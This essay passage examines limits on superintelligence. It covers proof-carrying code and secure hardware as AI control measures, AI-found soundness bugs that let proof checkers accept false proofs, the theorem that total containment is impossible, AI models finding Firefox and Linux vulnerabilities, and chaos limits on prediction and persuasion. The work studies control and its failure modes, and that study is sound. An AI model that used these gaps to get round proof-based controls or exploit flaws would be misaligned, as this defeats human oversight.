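Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs to control superintelligence. Their central claim is that a system, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets the receiver's specification, and the receiver's computer checks the proof before running the program. In their plan, an AI system may write the program and the proof, but people choose the specification, and the AI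 system never writes the checker.

Secure hardware would apply the same rule to physical machines. Graphics processors would run only programs that came with proofs, and DNA synthesisers would make only sequences with a proof of safety. If an attacker tried to open the hardware, sensors would trigger the erasure of its secret keys.

This plan would let a defender use an AI system without trusting it, because a simple checker can verify the proof the system finds. Finding the proof may take great intelligence, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to become good at this search, partly by dividing it up. If each half of a proof has 2ⁿ candidates, searching for both halves together involves 2²ⁿ combinations, while searching for them separately involves only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates. When n is 50, this reduces the work from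 about 10³⁰ to about 2 × 10¹⁵.

Their forecast has held up well. In 2022, the best system they cite could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a Metamath collection. By 2026, Anthropic had announced a 13-million-line, machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof would be enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if there is no proof that one is safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a superintelligence might find it. But the proof may have to cover every state, and a computer with a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion of them. A system could therefore be safe even though nobody could write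 down the proof.

### Dickson's reply

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers that matter are in the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain errors in the program but did not cover a short circuit, a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

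Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people means simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a prediction to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He does support using AI to write verified software.

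Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that it matches the machine described in the proof. Somebody could have added a hidden circuit, and the owner might have to take the machine apart to find it. He expects AI to help with writing proofs, but sees little sign that it will soon supply the missing models and data.

A commenter on the post objected that Dickson had chosen an unnecessarily difficult specification. Other supporters of formal verification have proposed synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That specification is much closer to the message table, because the program only has to compare the requested sequence with a list. But an attacker who designed a new pathogen would not need anything on the list, so people could still die even though the proof was correct.

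Tegmark and Omohundro list the gap between a model and a machine among the problems still to solve, and suggest that researchers could prove limits on how far a physical device departs from its model. In the notation of the first section, this would mean proving a bound on e(k), the chance that an assumption fails, as well as on c. Engineers can do this for some faults. If a random error flips a given bit once in a billion years, a designer can calculate how much spare memory makes a failure acceptably rare. Such a bound is much harder to prove when an attacker chooses which bit to flip.

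Tegmark and Omohundro's case is strongest when the forbidden event happens inside a computer, such as logging in without a password. The specification can then describe the event exactly, and the proof guarantees the outcome as long as the hardware and the rest of the trusted computing base work correctly. Dickson's objection has the most force when the specification has to include a word like "harm". Tegmark and Omohundro hope to cover both kinds of case, but nobody has a specification of harm to people that a checker could use.

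### lean-zip

A test in April 2026 showed how well a proof can work inside a computer. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and had proved parts of it correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. For every file x smaller than a gigabyte, one of the main theorems is that

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

This theorem alone does not guarantee that the program makes files smaller, because it would also be true of a program that only copied them. It does not cover a file that an attacker has written by hand and that "compress" would never produce. lean-zip gets much of its protection against such files from the Lean language, which prevents many memory errors.

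*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a blog post, describes how its author set a Claude agent to attack the program. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs, and the agent wrote 48 attack files by hand. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

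The agent found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved any theorems. If a header gave a file's size as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but a 64-bit number goes back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, then let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte archive could trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

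The absence of bugs in 105 million runs is only modest evidence about what a far more capable attacker could do, since there are 2¹²⁴⁸ possible 156-byte files. The runtime bug is more informative, because it was an ordinary buffer overflow in code that the proofs assumed to be correct, and an agent available in April 2026 found it over a weekend.

### Proofs of false statements

The checker is also part of the trusted computing base, and an error there can be worse than one in the runtime. A soundness bug allows a checker to accept a proof of a false statement, and one false statement is enough to prove any other. If the checker accepts 0 = 1, an attacker can multiply both sides by c, the count in the message table, to get 0 = c. The checker would then accept a proof that the version with the faulty "remove" command is safe, because the count is always 0.

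During 2026 AI systems became good at finding such bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, an older and widely used proof assistant. Lean (2026) announced on 22 July that Patrick Hulin had found a soundness bug in its kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A proof assistant's kernel is the small part that checks the final proof, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run a malicious program alongside the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

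Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) explains the procedure behind the conjecture. It takes any whole number above zero, halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Kumar had produced the apparent disproof with AI assistance, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

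Kumar's proof relied on a different bug in each checker. The developers explain how in an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types of data, and a definition can include a parameter that none of the data uses. In some definitions, Lean's kernel discarded such a parameter before checking it, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. nanoda did check the parameter, but it had a bug in how it checked expressions that pick one field out of a record. Kumar's proof put an invalid expression of that kind in the unused parameter, so Lean's kernel never checked it and nanoda wrongly accepted it.

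On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. They released a corrected version dated the same day and warned that the bug could get past comparator. nanoda's developer had already fixed its flaw a week earlier, after a report by Jeremy Chen, so the disproof passed only an out-of-date copy of nanoda. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

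*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a security advisory of 2 August, uses the flaw to prove that 0 = 1. It states that no stable release contained the fix, but Lean's notice shows that one did. The advisory is right about the consequences for security certificates. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products, requires a mathematical proof that a design matches its specification. If someone had used Lean for that proof, an inspector would have to recheck it with the corrected kernel.

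Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening." Lean's August release fixed three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth, and one of them could also get past comparator. The September release fixed three soundness issues that the developers found by using AI systems to attack the kernel, according to Lean's release notes.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found a related problem outside the kernel while using GPT-5.6. Lean's logical definition gave an empty text for a request for one byte of text at an extremely distant position, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A careful reader could have caught this because Lean listed the compiler's correctness as an extra assumption. The Lean team fixed the underlying memory error within about three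 hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that nobody can prove a falsehood under consistent rules, and none of these bugs was in the rules of logic. But their plan depends on real checkers, and between 25 and 28 July a false proof passed one in public. The plan would also expose those checkers to exactly the kind of prover that would search for soundness bugs. Mathematicians who use Lean honestly face much less risk, because the Collatz bug was almost impossible to trigger by accident. Lean's ordinary front end caught the invalid expression, so an attacker had to send it directly to the kernel.

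### What a second checker adds

A defender can require several independent checkers to accept every proof. The attacker must then find a bug in each checker and write one proof that exploits all of them. This is a weaker defence than lengthening a key, where each added bit doubles the work, because the attacker can look for the bugs separately. If one bug takes a month to find and another takes two, finding both takes three months, plus the time needed to combine them.

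The greater benefit is that one checker without a usable bug is enough, however intelligent the attacker is, just as one sound encryption system is enough to protect a hybrid of two.

Checkers can also fail together, as the two halves of a hybrid can. One alternative checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. Several checkers may run on the same faulty processor, and none of them can detect a wrong specification. Users must also keep them up to date, as nanoda's users discovered. Still, a checker is a far smaller target than an operating system, and programmers can keep it small enough to prove correct. That proof would itself need checking, but people can also carefully read a few hundred lines of code.

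### No program can judge every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. It concludes that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. The theorem also seems to threaten the whole approach of proving programs correct.

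In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program called Halt could do this. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and uses Halt to predict whether P would stop if given its own text. Contrary runs forever if Halt predicts that P would stop, and stops otherwise. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt must be wrong.

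Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a program, Harm, that correctly decides whether any given program is harmful. They apply it to the following program, where T is any program running in isolation and I is its input.

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    harm humans
```

HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist.

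The proof is correct, but it concerns a judge that must answer correctly about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can still predict what many individual programs will do. The message table is one example, and seL4 is a much larger one. A defender who can choose which program to run can write one that is designed to be proved correct.

A defender can also refuse any program that does not come with a valid proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the control system must stop harmful programs and allow all the others. The second requirement makes the task impossible. A proof checker must not accept harmful programs, but it may reject harmless ones. If someone submits HaltHarm with a T that nobody can prove will run for ever, the checker rejects it for lack of a proof. The rejected program may be harmless, but the checker can reject it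 without the defender having to decide whether T halts. The defender could also give each program a time limit. It is easy in principle to decide whether a program stops within a million steps, by running it for that long.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. It would need to work on problems like epidemics and poverty, with the state of the world as its input, and today's verification methods handle only narrow classes of programs. This may well be true, but the objection is about how useful a restricted system would be, and it does not follow from the theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro accept part of the objection. They regard the inner workings of language models as too messy to verify, and hope to extract what the models have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with proofs. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model.

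The defender may not have to prove anything about the AI system itself. seL4's integrity theorem covers every application that runs on the kernel, whatever the application is designed to do. If the proof's assumptions hold, even an application written by a superintelligence cannot change data that it has no permission to change. It can still do anything its permissions allow, which might include sending messages to the people who run the computer.

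## Whether the flaws in a program can run out

Almost all the software people use has no proof of correctness, so an attacker can look for a vulnerability, a flaw that makes a program do something its owner forbids. Defenders might still reach a ceiling without a proof if they found and fixed every vulnerability in a program, because even a superintelligence would then have nothing in it to exploit.

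The best evidence on whether they can get that far comes from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Researchers had been attacking and repairing its code for more than two decades when AI models began seriously searching it for flaws in 2026.

### Mozilla's case

Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks early that year and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox during 2025. The model also found 90 lesser bugs, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*.

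Mozilla then built its own system, in which many copies of a model worked in parallel, each on one file. The basic instruction to each copy was that its file contained a bug, and that it should find the bug and write a test to trigger it. Using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, this system found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of these as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. A sample of the bugs that Mozilla published includes one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month. Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken* puts the total for all of 2025 at 258.

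In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley (identified in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026), is hopeful about defending against zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the defender does not yet know of. He argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert labour finding it, while defenders had to cover all the code and their automatic tools missed many flaws that a person could find. Mythos, he says, could find every kind of flaw that people can, so defenders could now search everything cheaply.

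That would not be enough if a more intelligent attacker could find flaws that people and current models cannot. Holley doubts that such flaws exist in Firefox. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and its engineers build the browser in modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct. He concludes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. But he adds in a footnote that if AI systems write more of the code and it outgrows human understanding, bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

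Few people dispute that the defects in a program are finite, since code of finite length can contain only so many mistakes. Holley's argument depends on the stronger claim that defenders can find all of them. His evidence about elite researchers supports this claim less than it seems to, because it relies on judgements people made after the model had shown them each bug, and recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it.

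The argument from modules also has a weakness, because two parts that are each correct can fail in combination. Triggering the 15-year-old bug required carefully arranging rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. A program with 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs, and nobody can reason about every pair.

### What later models found

In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. In July, it fixed two critical flaws for which attack code was already public (The Hacker News, *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws*, 2026).

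A much more direct test of Holley's claim came on 5 November, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that several generations of leading models had already helped to harden the browser. The model also showed that 30 known bugs were more serious than people had thought, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws*.

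Some of the 81 may have entered the code after April, in which case Mythos did not miss them. But Firefox's bugs tend to survive for a long time, so it is unlikely that all 81 are that new. So the spring searches probably left dozens of serious flaws for a better model to find.

Holley's other prediction, that better models would not discover strange new kinds of flaw, has been more accurate. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, of which OpenAI had reported 41. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* counts 97 of the 167 as "use-after-free" errors, a type that programmers have known about for decades. In these errors, the program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back, so an attacker who fills that memory in the meantime can feed the program false data.

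The number of fixes is harder to interpret. Mozilla used to publish many internally discovered bugs under a single CVE, the standard reference number for a vulnerability, and now gives each its own. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. But Mozilla's April figure of 423 already counted bugs individually, so it can be roughly compared with the autumn figures. Firefox 160 fixed more than 100 vulnerabilities, according to Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026), and Firefox 161 fixed 110, according to International Business Times' *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button*. Including Firefox 159, three releases two weeks apart fixed at least 377 vulnerabilities, or over 60 a week. That is down from a peak of about 100 a week in April, but still about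 twelve times the 2025 rate of five a week, before the models arrived.

### Sparse or dense

Security researchers had long disagreed about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If a program has only a few, each repair removes a good part of what attackers could use. If it has thousands, an attacker who loses one can easily find another, and repairing them one at a time may be wasted effort.

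Eric Rescorla, who later became Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that looking for vulnerabilities might well be wasted effort. He studied the discovery dates of known vulnerabilities in several operating systems. If the flaws were running out, discoveries should have become rarer as each system aged, but he found no clear evidence that they had. He also pointed out that announcing a flaw tells attackers about it, and many users are slow to install the fix.

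Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. They traced each vulnerability to the version that introduced it and followed the system through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. People reported flaws in the oldest code less and less often. The decline was statistically significant but slow, and half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived at least 2.6 years after the study began.

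A falling rate of discovery can mean that few flaws remain, or that the remaining ones are too hard for the people looking to find. Neither study could distinguish between these explanations. Mozilla fixed a fairly steady 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025. An observer could not have predicted from that record that a model released a few months later could find hundreds more.

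Other researchers asked how often two parties find the same flaw, which should be common if vulnerabilities are sparse. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the defender does not know about. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) they estimated that outsiders discover and disclose only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile of such exploits each year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a higher rate of rediscovery, roughly 15 to 20 per cent within a year, among flaws reported to the makers of browsers and other software.

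The two figures probably differ because they cover different groups of flaws. People who report bugs to a company tend to find the easier ones, so they often find the same ones, while the owner of a secret stockpile has reason to collect flaws that others are likely to miss. A serious attacker's collection looks more like the one RAND studied. On that evidence, a defender who fixed one flaw at random in 2017 had only a small chance of spoiling an attack someone was holding in reserve.

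### A stock that refills

Two simple models with invented numbers illustrate what would have to happen for the flaws to run out.

In the first, programmers add a new flaws each month, and defenders find and fix a fraction r of the stock S. The stock stops changing when the flaws removed equal the flaws added:

rS = a, so S = a/r.

If 20 new flaws appear each month and the search finds 5 per cent of the stock, S settles at 400. Suppose a new AI model then raises r to 50 per cent.

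| Month | Stock at the start | Found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 220 | 110 |
| 3 | 130 | 65 |
| 4 | 85 | about 43 |
| Eventually | 40 | 20 |

After the new model arrives, the number of fixes jumps and then falls back to its earlier level of 20 a month, even though only a tenth as many flaws remain. A month with few fixes is therefore weak evidence of how many flaws are left. The program also never runs out of flaws while new ones keep being added.

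Even a tenfold reduction may not do the defender much good, because the attacker needs only one flaw. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding any particular flaw before the defender removes it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^S.

With 400 flaws this is practically certain. With 40 the chance is still 87 per cent, and with four it is 19 per cent. To reach four, the defender also has to reduce a, by catching mistakes before they reach users. Mozilla planned to do this by having models check each code change as programmers submit it. If such checks caught nine new flaws in ten, a would fall from 20 to 2 and the stock from 40 to 4.

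Firefox's layers of defence further improve the defenders' odds. The browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. Defenders could stop such an attack by fixing every flaw of either kind.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose that one of the 20 new flaws each month is too subtle for the defender's tools. For these flaws, r is zero, so they accumulate at 12 a year as long as the program is in use. When a more capable AI model appears, it can find years of them at once. The Firefox fixes fit this pattern better than they fit a single improvement in r. Under the model in the table, the rate of fixes would have returned almost to its old level within six months of April, and it did not. Mozilla may also have been adding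 flaws faster or spending more on searching, and the number of fixes is not enough to separate these explanations.

### Estimating how many are left

The second model is one that biologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks. Applied to software, suppose that one search finds 200 flaws, and another, working independently on the same code, finds 150, with 100 in common. The second search found half of the first one's flaws. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 150 must be half of all the flaws there are, so the total is

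200 × 150 / 100 = 300.

The two searches together found 250 different flaws, which leaves about 50.

The calculation works only if finding a flaw in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. AI models break this assumption because their developers train them on much the same text and code, and they tend to notice the same things. The more alike two searchers are, the more their findings overlap and the fewer flaws appear to remain. If shared habits had raised the overlap from 100 to 140, for example, the estimated total would fall to 214. The two searches would have found 210 different flaws between them, so only four would appear to be left.

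A shared blind spot is worse, because the data can't be used to detect it. Suppose the program contains 300 flaws that both models can find and another 300 that neither can. Two independent searches of the first 300 would produce the same figures of 200, 150 and 100, so the estimate would still be 300 when the true total was 600. The estimate would also be 300 if the hidden group numbered 3,000.

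Defenders can reduce the problem by comparing searchers that work in very different ways, such as a language model, a human expert and a fuzzer. They could also run a new model on old code. If GPT-6 Cyber searched Firefox as it stood before the April repairs, the share of its discoveries that were already among Mythos's 271 would roughly indicate how thorough Mythos's search had been. That share would again overstate Mythos's thoroughness if the two models searched in similar ways, and it would give no information about flaws that both had missed.

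The similarity that spoils the estimate also helps the defender. When attacker and defender use models of similar ability, the defender removes largely the same flaws the attacker would have found, and the overlap should be much higher than the 5.7 per cent in RAND's data. Mozilla's hope is therefore most reasonable against attackers no better equipped than Mozilla. A superintelligence could still find the flaws that both current models overlook.

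### Repairs that arrive late or never

A flaw remains useful to attackers until the repair reaches the user's machine. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's spring effort, and since September Mozilla has released a new version of Firefox every two weeks. Few other projects can do that. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that finding flaws does not by itself protect anybody, and that open-source maintainers have to sort through more reports in the same limited time.

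The Linux kernel, which runs most servers and Android phones, gives an idea of how much repair work there is. GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in it, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same testing system. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, and that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. After the maintainers accept a patch, each phone manufacturer still has to pass it on to its customers.

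Publishing a repair also creates a danger, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the change, work out what the flaw was, and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. Mozilla temporarily withholds its bug reports for this reason, but Firefox's code is public, so attackers can still see the changes. A capable model makes the comparison faster, which gives users less time to update.

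Some machines never receive the repair. Firefox 159 does not run on Windows 8.1 or anything older, and Tamindir reports that Mozilla will support a separate version for those systems only until March 2027. In the first model, abandoned software has a and r both equal to zero, so its stock of flaws stays the same while attackers become better at finding them. Many cheap routers and cameras already run abandoned software, and an attacker who controls one can often use it to reach better-protected machines on the same network.

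These reasons suggest that many systems will stay open to attack for years, but they do not show that flaws cannot run out. A defender with enough money could stop adding features, install every patch on the day it is released and throw away old devices. A harder objection is that there may be flaws nobody knows to look for.

### Kinds of flaw nobody has thought of

Mozilla's search worked so well partly because the models could check whether they had succeeded. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) quotes Grinstead explaining that the system filters out false reports reliably as long as it has a clear condition to test. For memory errors, the condition is whether a tool called AddressSanitizer raises an alarm, and Mozilla saw fewer than 15 false reports in total. But this kind of search finds only the types of failure that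 somebody has already defined. If a model found a new type that set off no alarm, the system might well discard it.

People have overlooked whole types of flaw in code that was easy to read. Since the 1970s, programmers using the C language have displayed text with a function called printf. It treats certain symbols in the text as instructions, and one of them writes a number into memory. Around 1999 and 2000, attackers realised that if a program passed a user's text straight to printf, the user could take over the program by including those symbols. The mistake was usually a single line, and programmers had read such lines for more than two decades without seeing the danger. This counts against Holley's argument that code which people can understand has no surprises left. But once people knew about the mistake, compilers began to warn of it and it became rare, so a type of flaw can run out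 too.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the processors of nearly every computer. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work may already have copied data into the cache, a small memory from which the processor can fetch data more quickly. An attacker can arrange for the discarded instructions to read one byte of a secret and then fetch one of 256 items, depending on the byte's value. The attacker then times a fetch of each item to find out which one is in the cache, and so learns the byte.

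Processor makers had used this kind of guessing since the 1990s, and it worked as they intended. A program could leak its secrets without containing any mistake, so removing every bug from Firefox would not have prevented the attack. A proof like seL4's would not have prevented it either, because it does not cover timing. Mozilla confirmed that a web page could use such methods to read private data, and at first responded by making the clocks available to web pages less precise.

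Three teams discovered Meltdown independently, which suggests that by 2017 good researchers could find it and that the discovery didn't depend on one person's exceptional insight. Nobody knows how many comparable flaws a much more intelligent attacker could find. The fish-counting method cannot estimate that number, because it needs at least two searchers who have already found some.

Defenders can prepare for part of this by removing what an attack needs instead of looking for each flaw. Outside researchers had escaped from Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their default behaviour. Mozilla changed the browser so that nobody could alter those templates in its most privileged process. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI search, they saw that the models had tried this escape many times and failed every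 time. The change blocks any attack that depends on altering those templates, including ones nobody has thought of, but an attacker may still find an escape that does not involve altering them.

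## Limits on predicting and persuading people

Many security problems involve a person whose behaviour the attacker has to predict or change. Even if Mozilla removed every flaw from Firefox, an attacker could still write to its users and ask for their passwords. The lone machine in Hoel's no-win scenario would start with almost nothing and need people's help. The case for a ceiling on prediction is easier to state exactly than the case for one on persuasion, because it comes from physics.

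### How quickly errors grow

If a forecaster measures the starting state of a chaotic system with an error of δ, the error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is a number that describes how fast errors grow in that system. The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every day, which makes λ about 0.69 per day, and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one. The forecast then lasts ten days. Each tenfold improvement in the instruments' accuracy adds 3.3 days. A 20-day forecast needs instruments 1,000 times more accurate than the original ones, and a 40-day forecast needs instruments a billion times more accurate.

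A simplified pinball table shows how severe this can be. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 centimetres between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. It hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in the surface's angle is at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius, and the reflection doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, of length L, its path is off by at least

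2dL/R = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

Quantum mechanics sets a physical limit finer than atomic precision. Under its uncertainty principle, the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exactly its velocity can be. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, this would allow an initial error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and the ball would be predictable for about 22 bounces. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the ball that well, since heat jostles the atoms on its surface. But even a measurement ten million times finer than atomic precision would gain an attacker only about ten bounces.

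### The weather

Heninger and Johnson put the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days. Beyond that, they write, simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. They also note that forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate, and guess that exponential growth in computing power has been offsetting exponential growth in difficulty, as the formula would suggest.

The atmosphere may be even less predictable than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate. Errors about small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors about large weather systems, and then spread to those systems. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement added four days to a forecast, the second added two, the third added one, and so on, all the improvements together would add less than eight days. Hassanzadeh,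 Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect. It would put a ceiling on forecasting even if quantum physics did not limit measurement.

An experiment with an AI weather model seemed to challenge that ceiling. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 using GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. After many repetitions, the error at ten days had fallen by 86 per cent on average. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill until day 33.

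A real forecaster could not have done this, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim accept that nobody yet knows how to find such states in real time, but they argue that the states' existence suggests the atmosphere is predictable at large scales for at least a month.

There is good reason to doubt this, because some of the changes to the starting states must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. If the changes had only corrected errors in the measured weather, they should have helped another model about as much. The same starting states reduced the four-day error by 62 per cent in GraphCast but by only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design.

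Vonich and Hakim have since become less confident in their interpretation of the 30-day result. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model to fit the known weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. When they adjusted the model separately for each day, the reduction was 87 per cent. Changing enough numbers to match a known outcome can produce a good fit, and they write that possible overfitting makes their interpretation more uncertain.

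AI weather models are also of little use for finding the limit of weather prediction, because they mostly lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast features of the weather. The models learn how those features affect large weather systems on average, but don't reproduce the errors that grow from them. A version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps is skilful up to 9.3 days ahead. A version that uses one-hour steps shows error growth much more like that of a physical simulation, but is skilful only up to two days ahead.

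Ordinary weather forecasts still reach about ten days ahead, but simulations that Vonich and Hakim review put the eventual limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. A superintelligence might well add a week or more to today's forecasts, but there is no sign that it could predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson extend this reasoning to people. Manipulating someone is easier if the manipulator can predict how they will respond to anything they see or hear. If chaos in the brain makes some responses unpredictable even to a superintelligence, the superintelligence will have more difficulty gaining precise, long-term control over a person.

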